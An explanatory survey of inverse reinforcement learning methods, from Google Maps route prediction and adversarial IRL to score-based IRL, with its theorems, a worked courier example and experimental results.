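*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares all of these approaches on the 110 million trips mentioned earlier, using a road network with 200 million states. Researchers at Google learned a reward instead of a policy because a policy would need separate instructions for every destination, while one reward per road segment works for all of them. Google can compute these rewards in advance and run an ordinary route search when someone asks for directions.

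The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route. These are the results for driving in nine test cities:

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a separate weight for each road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, keeping only the most probable reward | 45.2% | 49.9% |
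| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP) | 45.5% | 50.3% |

RHIP, the researchers' own method, models the traveller as choosing probabilistically for the first few steps and then taking the best route to the destination. It reduces to the maximum-margin method with no probabilistic steps, to Bayesian IRL with one, and to maximum entropy with unlimited steps. RHIP was most accurate with ten steps, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, but an advantage of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence. Using a more flexible reward made far more difference than the choice among the three probabilistic methods.

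The worldwide driving model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It raised the share of exactly matched routes from 42.8% to 49.6%, which is the 16% relative improvement already described. The 24% improvement was for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in some regions. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some probably follow routes that Google had already suggested.

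Some of what the model learned corrected errors in the map data rather than reflecting drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. This improves the directions, but it would mislead anyone who interpreted the reward as a measure of what drivers enjoy.

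### Guided cost learning

The backward pass requires a list of states and the connections between them. A road map provides this list, but a robot that moves continuously has none, so *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates the expectation term in the gradient from sampled trajectories instead.

The samples come from a distribution q that is easy to draw from. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between q and the model by giving each sampled trajectory the weight exp(return)/q(h). It works well only if q often produces the trajectories that contribute most to Z. Under the courier's true weights, Z is about 424 and route A contributes 403 of that, so a sampler that rarely takes A will usually miss most of the total.

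Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler while it learns the reward. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning move the sampler towards trajectories with a high return, with a bonus for staying varied. The importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch, so the method doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem each time. According to Gleave and Toyer, the original system also mixed in an approximation of the demonstrator's behaviour and needed a specially designed reward network.

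### Adversarial imitation and adversarial IRL

Alternately training a reward and a sampler resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates examples and another, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish them from real data. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the policy is the generator. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the demonstrator, and the policy is trained to maximize D.

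The best possible discriminator outputs p_E / (p_E + p_π), where p_E and p_π are how often the demonstrator and the policy produce a given state and action. Once the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, p_E and p_π are equal and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a discriminator is useless as a reward because it rates every action the same. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reward that could train another one.

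Adversarial IRL (AIRL), their own method, makes the reward recoverable by fixing the form of the discriminator:

D = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy's probability π(a | s) is known, so only f has to be learned. The policy's training signal is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy therefore maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL. When the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, D is still 0.5, but f now equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. This logarithm is the soft *advantage* of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives in that state.

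The advantage is a valid reward, but it is tied to the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the courier turns left at a junction 90% of the time, f is about −0.1 for left and −2.3 for right. An agent trained on these numbers will keep turning left after the bridge on the left has closed. To separate the goal from the route, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a term for potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy the same:

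f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, provided that training reaches its optimum, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and the true reward also depends only on the state. Any two states must also be connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from some common state. An ordinary grid fails this condition unless the agent can stay put. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so two squares reachable in one step from the same square share a colour, and no chain joins white squares to black ones. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard test environments satisfy the condition.

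The split made a clear difference when Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a trained program's demonstrations and then changed the environment. In a maze where they moved a wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl, scoring 130. The policy copied by GAIL scored −59 and didn't move forward. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred, but the ant scored less than half of what was possible.

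In unchanged environments, AIRL without the state-only restriction did about as well as GAIL. Adding the restriction cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 in one of these environments, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

The best discriminator depends on the current policy, and vice versa, so each update to one changes the problem the other is solving. AIRL's guarantees apply once both have converged, and Gleave and Toyer note that f may not be a true advantage before then. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* that adversarial methods can suffer from mode collapse, in which the policy reproduces only a narrow part of the demonstrator's behaviour.

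Results also depend on whether the discriminator classifies whole trajectories or single steps. An earlier proposal used whole trajectories, which is closer to the 2008 model. When Fu and colleagues implemented it with 50 demonstrations, it failed on all but the simplest task. The discriminator easily overfitted and gave the policy little useful guidance. Classifying single steps provides many more training examples and less variable estimates.

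Good results can be misleading too. Many test tasks end when the robot falls over, and some reward networks can only output positive numbers until then, so any reward they learn favours staying upright. Gleave and Toyer cite work showing that a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They recommend comparing methods on tasks of fixed length, where falling over doesn't cut off the reward.

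### Dropping the adversary and the inner loop

Several recent methods don't use an adversary. IQ-Learn learns a soft Q-function directly and recovers the reward by rearranging the equation for Q. Maximum-likelihood IRL still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but makes only a small policy update after each change to the reward. PIRO, a 2025 method, stabilises this kind of training by limiting how much each update can change the reward.

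In 2026, two groups extracted rewards from *diffusion policies*, which have become a standard way to train robots by imitation. Training adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To act, the robot starts with a random action and removes noise step by step. The network in effect learns the gradient of log π(a | s), which points toward actions the demonstrator is more likely to take.

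Under maximum-entropy IRL, this gradient contains information about the reward. In the causal model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V(s) doesn't depend on the action, differentiating with respect to the action removes it:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

A trained diffusion policy therefore gives the slope of Q without a discriminator or further planning. But the slope determines Q only up to an unknown constant for each state. Ji and colleagues prove that it can be used to rank the actions within a state, but not to determine which states are better to be in.

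EnergyFlow learns a single number for each state and action and uses its slope to remove the noise. This design prevents circular preferences, in which one action is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first. A network that predicts the directions freely could imply such preferences. On five simulated robot tasks, EnergyFlow succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy.

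Ji and colleagues trained new agents on the learned numbers as a reward. With the raw numbers, the agents stopped improving early. When the researchers subtracted an average for each state, the agents did nearly as well as with a detailed reward that had access to the true task. On one task, fitting a nut onto a peg, the new agents succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same as EnergyFlow's imitation policy. The reward therefore contains enough information to relearn the task, but this result doesn't show that relearning it this way works better than imitation. The reward is also close to the advantage that AIRL recovers without its state-only restriction, so it would probably transfer poorly to a changed environment.

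Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, try to fill in the missing amount for each state. Their method has three stages, each run once:

1. Fit a Q-function whose slope matches the diffusion policy's, keeping the demonstrator's actions slightly above nearby alternatives, and estimate V from it.
2. Choose an offset for each state that keeps the implied rewards small from one step to the next and makes the value zero where the task ends, then estimate V again.
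3. Calculate the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′) and train a network to reproduce it.

The second stage relies on a preference for small rewards, much like Ng and Russell's penalty, because the demonstrations alone cannot determine the reward. The preference is still useful, since removing the offset made the results worse on the tasks tested. On six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen, training took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, including the diffusion policy, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 hours for the fastest competing method on each task. The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for maximum-likelihood IRL and 0.66 for AIRL.

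The method never interacts with the environment during training, but it needs recorded transitions from a simple reference policy as well as the demonstrations. Its results worsened as the number of demonstrations fell. Chen and colleagues tested each reward in the environment where they had learned it. Their reward can depend on the action as well as the state, so Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. It is an open question whether the reward would still work after a wall moves or a leg fails.

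## How does score-based inverse reinforcement learning work?

Score-based inverse reinforcement learning (SBIRL) grew out of work on telephone dialogue systems, where expert demonstrations are expensive but recordings of uncertain quality are plentiful.

### From recorded calls to a reward

In a dialogue system, a program called the dialogue manager decides what to say next, such as asking for a date or asking the caller to confirm one. Researchers can collect demonstrations by having a hidden person make these decisions instead. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, object that such experiments are expensive and that for some decisions nobody is an expert. Their own system booked technicians' visits for customers with a faulty landline, and it had to choose a neutral, calm or dynamic style of speech. No person can confidently demonstrate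 the best style, but the researchers had 740 recorded calls, each of which the caller had rated between −1 and 1.

El Asri and colleagues built on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (Freire da Silva, Reali Costa and Lima, 2006), which proposed learning from an evaluator who says which of two policies is better. They used numerical ratings instead, which let them fit a reward to the evaluations directly, and they tried two ways of doing so.

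The first, reward shaping, estimates the value V(s) of each state from the ratings of the calls that passed through it. The agent then receives γV(s′) − V(s) for moving from s to s′, plus V(s₀) at the start. When these rewards are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

return = γᵀ V(s_T)

for a call that ends in state s_T after T steps. The return therefore depends only on the length of the call and where it ended, so the method works only if the final state is a good indicator of how the call went.

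The second method, distance minimisation, finds the rewards whose discounted sums come closest to the ratings. In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) stated the general problem of inferring a reward function from a collection of dialogues, some of them scored, and then trained dialogue policies on the results. In 2016 El Asri and colleagues renamed the method SBIRL, applied it to features of states instead of transitions, and proved how its errors depend on the data. Burchfiel and colleagues published a separate analysis the same year under the older name, distance-minimisation IRL (DM-IRL).

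### Why not pay the score at the end?

Giving the agent the score as a reward for the final state fails in the courier example. Routes A and B end in the same state, with the parcel delivered, but the judge gives them 6 and 3. A reward for reaching that state has to be a single number, and the natural choice is the average, 4.5. The agent then has no reason to avoid mud. With any discounting, it prefers B, because B takes three steps and A takes four.

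One could instead attach each score to its own recording, so that A ends with a reward of 6 and B with a reward of 3. El Asri and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline in 2013. The final reward needs a correction for discounting, because a judge who prefers short calls has already taken length into account. With γ = 0.99, a score of −1 given after 20 turns contributes −0.82 to the return from the start, so the agent could increase its return by prolonging a call that was going badly. Dividing the score by the discount, here 0.99²⁰, makes the return from the start equal the score.

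Even with this correction, the agent has no reward for a new attempt until someone scores it, and the agent may need thousands of attempts to learn a policy. The score also comes only at the end of an attempt, so the agent has to work out by trial and error which of its actions mattered. A reward for each state can guide the agent from the first step and needs no further scoring.

### The algorithm

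SBIRL works as follows:

1. Collect n trajectories, h₁ to hₙ, from any source. They can be good, bad or random.
2. Have a judge give each trajectory one score, vᵢ.
3. Choose the features φ and a discount γ, and compute each trajectory's discounted feature sum, μ(hᵢ).
4. Find the weights θ that minimise the average squared difference between the scores and the returns they imply, (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − θ · μ(hᵢ))².
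5. Use r(s) = θ · φ(s) as the reward and train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Step 4 is a linear regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ (vᵢ − θ · μ(hᵢ)) μ(hᵢ) = 0, and solving for θ gives

θ = (Σ μ(hᵢ) μ(hᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ μ(hᵢ) vᵢ

The matrix in the first bracket has one row and one column per feature, so a computer can solve the problem quickly even when there are many trajectories. Unlike maximum-entropy IRL, the regression doesn't use transition probabilities or require planning.

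In 2012, El Asri and colleagues questioned the use of squared error because it measures numerical closeness to the scores, and for some purposes ranking the dialogues correctly may matter more.

### The courier's weights from three scores

Write r, m and d again for the weights on road steps, mud steps and deliveries. The scores 6, 3 and −5 give three equations:

- Route A: 4r + d = 6
- Route B: r + 2m + d = 3
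- Route C: 2r + m = −5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3r − 2m = 3. The third gives m = −5 − 2r, and substituting gives 7r = −7. So r = −1, m = −3 and d = 10, which are the true weights. Three accurate scores rule out both a positive reward for walking and a delivery worth nothing, which the demonstrations in the earlier sections could not do. Two of these scores are for routes the courier would rarely or never take.

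Now suppose the judge is slightly generous to route B and gives it 4. The same steps give 7r = −8, and the weights become about (−1.14, −2.71, 10.57). Route A is still the best of the three, so the agent's choice among them doesn't change, but its choices elsewhere might. For example, five extra road steps are better than two steps through mud under the true weights (−5 against −6) but slightly worse under the learned weights (−5.71 against −5.43), so the agent would walk through the mud.

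More scores help if they bear on the mistake. If the judge scores route B again and gives it 3, least squares fits the average, 3.5, and every error halves. Adding a correct score of 4 for a delivery route with six road steps gives (−1.11, −2.73, 10.55), which is hardly better, because that route contains no mud.

### When the scores don't determine the weights

The formula for θ fails if the matrix has no inverse, which happens when some change to the weights leaves every scored return the same. El Asri and colleagues had this problem with their 740 calls. One stage of the call always led back to the stage before it, so the transition into that stage was always followed by the transition back. They could estimate the combined reward for the two transitions from the ratings, but not the reward for each one.

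The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, so that the method minimises

Σ (vᵢ − θ · μ(hᵢ))² + κ ‖θ‖²

where κ is a small positive number. This version, known as Tikhonov or ridge regularisation, always has a unique solution. The solution can still be badly wrong. If the judge scores only routes A and B, any weights of the form (−1, −3, 10) + t(2, 3, −8) fit perfectly. With a very small penalty, the method picks the shortest of these, about (1.36, 0.55, 0.55). Those weights reproduce both scores, but they reward the courier for walking through mud and give route C a return of 3.3 when its true return is −5.

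Burchfiel and colleagues consider the case in which there are far more features than scores, as when a designer doesn't know which features matter and includes thousands. They use LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, Σ |θⱼ|, and tends to set most of the weights to exactly zero. This makes sense if only a few features matter. With routes A and B alone, however, LASSO with a very small penalty gives weights of about (1.5, 0.75, 0), which drops the delivery feature. Both routes deliver the parcel, so their scores don't show that delivery matters. The penalty is a way to select among rewards that fit the data, much like Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards, and it doesn't provide the information that a score for a route without a delivery would.

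### Judge and demonstrator

Burchfiel and colleagues summarise the difference between the two kinds of expert in a table, reworded here:

| | Learning from a judge | Learning from a demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Scores trajectories | Performs the task |
| What the method assumes | The scores are nearly right | The behaviour is nearly optimal |
| Planning | Once, after finding the reward | Repeatedly to find the reward, then again to find a policy |
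| Transition probabilities needed | The learner's | The learner's and the expert's |
| Reward learned | The expert's own | One that would produce the expert's behaviour |

The row on transition probabilities matters when the expert and the learner have different bodies. For example, a person may avoid a slope because it is slippery in shoes. A robot on tracks may wrongly infer that slopes are bad in themselves if it ignores the difference between its body and the person's. A judge's scores don't depend on how the person who made the trajectory moves.

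The table makes learning from demonstrations look slightly worse than it is. SCIRL, for example, finds a reward without repeated planning. The last row is also too favorable to scoring, since scores recover the expert's own reward only if they determine all the weights and the judge scores in the way the method assumes.

### What the method assumes about the judge

El Asri and colleagues assume that there are true weights θ* such that every score satisfies

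v = θ* · μ(h) + η(h), with the noise η(h) averaging zero

The judge scores a trajectory by adding up its discounted rewards, which are linear in the chosen features. The judge can be inconsistent, as long as the errors average to zero for every kind of trajectory.

Score-based IRL replaces a strong assumption about how demonstrators behave with a strong assumption about how scorers judge, namely that they add up rewards. Burchfiel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that ordinary IRL similarly assumes that demonstrators maximise a discounted sum of rewards. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that both methods rely on a strong assumption. A scorer who remembers mainly the best moment and the end of an attempt isn't adding up rewards.

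### From accurate scores to an accurate reward

A learner sees only how well its weights predict scores, and needs to know how close the reward for each state is to the truth. The first theorem that El Asri and colleagues prove connects the two. Suppose that on new trajectories the learned weights have an average squared error at most ε above that of the true weights. Then

average of (true reward − learned reward)² ≤ (λ_M / λ_m) ε

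The average on the left is over states drawn from some distribution ν, for instance the states in the recordings. λ_M is the largest eigenvalue of the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over those states, and measures how strongly a change in the weights can affect the reward. λ_m is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of μ(h)μ(h)ᵀ over trajectories, and measures how much the scores vary under the weight change that affects them least. If some weight change hardly affects any score, λ_m is close to zero and the learned reward may be far from the true one even though it predicts scores well.

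For the courier, suppose the three routes are equally common, and that road, mud and delivery are three equally common kinds of state. Then λ_M is 0.333, λ_m is 0.166, and the ratio is about 2. Raising any one score by 1 changes the prediction for that route by 1 and leaves the other two alone, so ε is 1/3 in each case and the theorem limits the squared reward error to 0.67. The actual errors differ a good deal:

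| Score raised by 1 | Change in road weight | Change in mud weight | Change in delivery weight | Average squared reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | +0.14 | −0.29 | +0.43 | 0.10 |
| Route B | −0.14 | +0.29 | +0.57 | 0.14 |
| Route C | +0.29 | +0.43 | −1.14 | 0.52 |

Route C is the only one without a delivery, so the learner relies on it to separate the reward for delivering from the penalty for travelling. An error in route C's score does nearly as much damage as the theorem allows. If route C became rare in the recordings, λ_m would shrink towards zero and the ratio would grow without limit.

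### From an accurate reward to a good policy

What matters in the end is how well the agent does under the true reward when it follows the best policy for the learned one. The second theorem bounds its loss, meaning the gap between its expected return and the best possible:

average squared loss ≤ [2(C* + Ĉ) / (1 − γ)²] (λ_M / λ_m) ε

The proof splits the loss into three parts: the error in estimating the truly best policy's value, the error in estimating the learned policy's value, and the difference between the two policies' values under the learned reward. The third part adds nothing to the bound, because the learned policy is at least as good as the truly best one under the learned reward. The bound therefore contains two coefficients, C* for the truly best policy and Ĉ for the learned one.

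These *concentrability coefficients* measure how much a policy concentrates on states that are rare in ν, where the learner has little evidence. If a policy spends 30% of its discounted time in a state that makes up 3% of ν, its coefficient is at least 10. If it visits a state that never occurs in ν, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that these coefficients are hard to estimate in practice.

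The remaining factor comes from the horizon. A small error in the reward recurs at every step, and the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, so the factor multiplies the squared loss by 10,000, or the loss itself by 100.

The third result gives the number of trajectories needed. For ordinary least squares with d features, n scored trajectories and noise of size σ, ε is about σ²d/n once n is large, plus terms that depend on the desired confidence. The squared errors in both theorems therefore shrink in proportion to d/n. Doubling the number of features requires about twice as many scores to keep the same error, and halving the typical error requires four times as many.

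The guarantee applies only above a minimum number of trajectories. With 100 features and 95% confidence, that minimum is about 5,900 even in the most favourable case, in which no trajectory has an unusually large feature sum. The paper's own experiments with 100 features used at most 1,000 trajectories, so the guarantee did not cover them, and their success is separate evidence about the method. The analysis also counts trajectories regardless of their length. El Asri and colleagues say that counting steps would be wiser but much harder.

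### Later theory without the eigenvalue ratio

Researchers have returned to this problem because language models often receive one mark for a whole answer. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse the same procedure, fitting per-step rewards to total scores by least squares. With at most H steps and returns between 0 and 1, they prove that the error in any policy's predicted return is at most on the order of

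H^{3/2} √(C log|R| / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, C is a concentrability coefficient for states and actions, and I have omitted a term for the desired confidence. The bound has no eigenvalue ratio because it concerns the returns of policies, whereas El Asri and colleagues' first theorem concerns the reward in each state. If two rewards give every scored trajectory the same return, the scores can't be used to tell them apart, but any policy that keeps to states and actions the recordings cover also earns the same return under both. In the landline system, for example, dividing the reward differently between two transitions that always occur together doesn't change a policy's return.

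C is calculated over individual states and actions instead of whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, the state is just the step number, and the recordings come from an agent that acts at random. A policy that always takes the first action is twice as likely as the random agent to take it at each step, so C is 2. But the policy is about a million times as likely to produce its full sequence of 20 actions. Before this result, researchers generally expected learning from total scores to depend on the larger number.

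A single score is still less informative than a reward for every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, quantify the difference for scores that are noisy but right on average. With each step's reward between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best return, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴. This is one factor of H more than with rewards at every step. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of scores needed by 16, or by 4 if the acceptable error doubles too. The extra factor of H appears even in a task with two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so it comes from compressing many rewards into one number. Their algorithm also evaluates policies pessimistically, assuming low rewards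 where there is little evidence. As a result, C depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, whereas El Asri and colleagues' bound also depends on how well the data cover whatever policy the learner chooses.

### A bound for the worst case

Burchfiel and colleagues assume nothing about how the trajectories arose or how the judge's errors are distributed. Let δ be the largest error in any score, and let ε now be the largest gap between a trajectory's score and its return under the learned weights. The learned return of every scored trajectory is then within δ + ε of its true return. The same bound holds for any weighted average of scored trajectories, because returns are linear in the feature sums.

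If the feature sums of both the truly best policy and the learned policy are such averages, the learner misjudges each of them by at most δ + ε. It may overrate its own and underrate the other, so

loss ≤ 2(δ + ε)

Geometrically, the feature sums of both policies must lie in the *convex hull* of the scored trajectories' feature sums, the region enclosed by a sheet wrapped tightly around them. When route B's score is raised to 4, δ is 1, and ε is 0 because the weights fit all three scores exactly. The bound is therefore 2, but the actual loss is zero because the agent still takes route A.

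The convex-hull condition requires at least one scored trajectory to be as good as the best policy is on average. This is because, if the best policy's feature sums are a weighted average of the scored trajectories' feature sums, its return is the same weighted average of their returns. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the method's main attraction, which is learning from mediocre attempts. A learner also can't fully check the condition, because it doesn't know the best policy's feature sums.

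Outside the hull, the guarantee is weaker. The error is at most α(δ + ε), where α grows as the learner extrapolates further from what the judge has scored. Suppose a new bridge gives the courier a route with two road steps and a delivery, for a true return of 8. This route lies outside the hull, since no scored route has a true return above 6. Its feature sum is 5/7 of A's plus 2/7 of B's minus 4/7 of C's, so α is 11/7, or about 1.6. With the generous score for B, the new route's return under the learned weights is 8.29, which correctly ranks it first. The error of 0.29 is far below the limit of 1.6. Scores of poor attempts are useful because the learner can extrapolate from them in this way.

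Unlike El Asri and colleagues' result, this bound doesn't improve with more data. Extra scores can only raise the largest error, even though averaging over them makes the weights more accurate. The bound suits small, systematic errors, such as rounding to whole marks, but is too loose for large random ones.

### Choosing which trajectories to score

A learner that can produce its own trajectories could ask the judge to score the most informative ones. For example, it could pick a feature sum unlike any seen so far and look for a policy that produces it. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding such a policy is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, even when all the numbers are small.

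Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into an MDP. The task in 3-SAT is to find values of variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the MDP, each variable has its own feature, and chance selects a clause. The agent picks one of the clause's three conditions, which adds 1 or −1 to that variable's feature. It then moves to a state for that variable, where it must add 1 or −1 again. The target is a total of zero for every feature. An agent that always makes the same choice in a variable's state can reach this target only if it never relies on the variable being true in one clause and false in another. A policy that reaches the target therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

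The argument depends on the policy being deterministic. If the agent may choose at random in the variable's state, it can always balance the total, whether or not the clauses have a solution. In general, linear programming can efficiently find a randomised policy with given average feature sums if one exists. So the hardness result is less of an obstacle when randomised policies are acceptable, although the feature sums of individual trajectories will vary around the target.

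In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) set no target. Their agent receives a score after each attempt and updates a regularised least-squares estimate of the reward, with one feature for each combination of state and action. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for feature sums whose returns are hard to estimate from past scores. Finding that policy is computationally hard, so they also offer a version that draws a random reward near the current estimate and finds the best policy for it. In both versions, the total loss over K attempts grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

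A learner has to account for its uncertainty about the reward when it explores. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can fail if it fits one reward to the scores and then explores as though that reward were correct. It can get stuck in a region where none of its observations reveal the error, and in the worst case it fails no matter how many attempts it makes. SBIRL also fits the reward before planning. This order is safe with a fixed set of recordings that cover the relevant states, but a system that gathers its own data has to consider reward fitting and planning together.

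### Scores that aren't sums

All the positive results for SBIRL assume that a score is a sum of rewards, but some natural scores are not sums. For example, a checker accepts a proof only if every step is correct, so the score is the product of the marks for the steps, each 0 or 1. Ren and Xie prove that with such scores a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories to do anything useful, where H is the number of steps, or about a million trajectories for 20 steps. This holds even when the transitions are deterministic and the recordings cover every state and action well. A trajectory with one mistake and a trajectory with ten both score 0, so nearly all of the scores are the same and the learner can't tell from them where the mistakes are.

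## What have experiments with scored trajectories shown?

Most experiments on learning from scores have used a simulated judge, a program that computes each trajectory's true return and usually adds some noise. No person has to score the trajectories, and researchers can check the learned reward against the true one. But the simulated judge is programmed to add up rewards, as SBIRL assumes people do. These experiments can therefore test how many scores a method needs and how much noise it tolerates. Only the few experiments with human judges test whether people score in a way the method can use.

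### Random decision problems

El Asri and colleagues generated 50 random MDPs, each with 100 states and five actions. Each action could lead to any of ten next states, and each state had a random reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 10. The features recorded only which state the agent was in, so the method had to learn 100 separate rewards. An agent acting at random produced trajectories averaging about 100 steps. The simulated judge added noise to each return and rounded the result to a whole number, as a person marking out of ten would.

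In the first test, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the number of scored trajectories ranged from 100 to 1,000. The researchers found the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much that policy lost under the true reward. As the theory predicts, the loss shrank towards zero as the number of trajectories grew. In the second test, they kept the number of trajectories at 500 and raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 5. The loss grew and varied more from run to run.

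In El Asri and colleagues' experiment, noise of 1 was roughly as large as the real differences between trajectories. They describe it as 10% of the highest possible score, but random trajectories rarely come close to 0 or 10. A rough calculation from the experiment's settings gives an average return of about 4.6 with a standard deviation of about 1. The method did well to learn anything from such noisy scores. Most of each trajectory also hardly affected its score, because at this discount a reward 30 steps from the start counts for only 4% of its value.

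### When are scores worth collecting?

The third test compared SBIRL with two methods that learn from demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and SCIRL. All three received the same trajectories, but only SBIRL received scores. The demonstrator took the best action in some states and acted at random in the others. El Asri and colleagues varied the proportion to find out how good the demonstrator had to be for the other methods to match SBIRL:

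| Trajectories | States where the demonstrator had to be optimal, projection | States where the demonstrator had to be optimal, SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 60% | about 40% |
| 500 | about 80% | about 55% |

The thresholds rise with more data because extra scores make SBIRL's reward more accurate, whereas extra demonstrations from a poor demonstrator contain more of the same poor behaviour.

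These results support the use of scores, but SCIRL also did well without them. With 300 trajectories, it did better than SBIRL even when the demonstrator acted at random in half of the states, so scoring those trajectories would have been wasted effort. SCIRL might need human demonstrators to be more competent than simulated ones, because a person with a bad habit makes the same wrong choice every time, and IRL can mistake that for a preference. Human judges can also have consistent biases, and the simulated judge had none.

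### Terrain in a satellite image

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method with far fewer trajectories. They divided a satellite image into a grid of 45 × 30 squares and gave each square a reward by hand: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees, with averages for mixed squares. The learner's five features were estimates, based on pixel colours, of how likely each kind of terrain was. The trajectories were random walks, and a simulated judge scored them.

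The researchers measured performance as a share of the best possible return, after shifting all the rewards so that the lowest was zero. Poor agents can score fairly high on this measure because, after the shift, grass earns 11 per step and road earns 20. An agent that stood on grass forever would get 0.55 of what it could earn on the road.

The method still performed well when scores were coarse or noisy. When the judge could give only five possible scores, 30 trajectories were enough for an average performance above 0.8. When random errors changed scores by up to 100%, the learner reached almost 0.8 after nine trajectories. These errors averaged to zero, as the theory of El Asri and colleagues requires.

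Burchfiel and colleagues then replaced the five features with about 63,000, including colour histograms and the outputs of filters that detect edges and textures. With LASSO and 30 accurate scores, performance was above 0.88. It remained good when the scores had errors of up to 12.5% and dropped noticeably with larger errors. Thirty scores can't determine 63,000 weights, but the agent only needs a reasonable total for each square, which many combinations of overlapping image features can probably give.

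The most demanding test split the image in two. Three demonstrators moved around the left half, each with a different handicap:

- The first got permanently stuck whenever it entered trees.
- The second had a 50% chance of getting out of trees at each attempt.
- The third moved in a random direction half the time.

All three also chose a wrong direction a quarter of the time. The learner, which had none of these handicaps, learned a reward from their scored trajectories and then had to navigate the right half. Burchfiel and colleagues report that it performed well there with a reasonable number of trajectories, again using all 63,000 features. The first demonstrator got stuck among the trees, but the judge's low scores kept the learner from inferring that trees were rewarding.

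### Booking an appointment

El Asri and colleagues also tested SBIRL on a task where the scores weren't constructed as sums of rewards. A spoken dialogue system had to agree on an appointment with a user. People had held 1,734 conversations with a real system of this kind and rated each one from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted these ratings from the number of turns, the number of times the speech recogniser rejected what the user said, the recogniser's average confidence, and a measure of task completion.

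The rest of the experiment used simulated users. The user and the system each had random preferences among 30 time slots, and the user accepted only its five favourites. The fitted model scored conversations in which the system acted at random, and SBIRL learned a reward from these scores. An agent then trained on that reward for 5,000 more conversations. For comparison, the researchers wrote a policy by hand that always checked what it had heard and accepted any slot in the upper half of the system's own preference scale. After 15 turns, it accepted any slot.

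| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Speech rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.878 |
| SBIRL, 500 scored conversations | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.796 |
| SBIRL, 1,000 scored conversations | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.791 |
| SBIRL, 1,500 scored conversations | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.790 |

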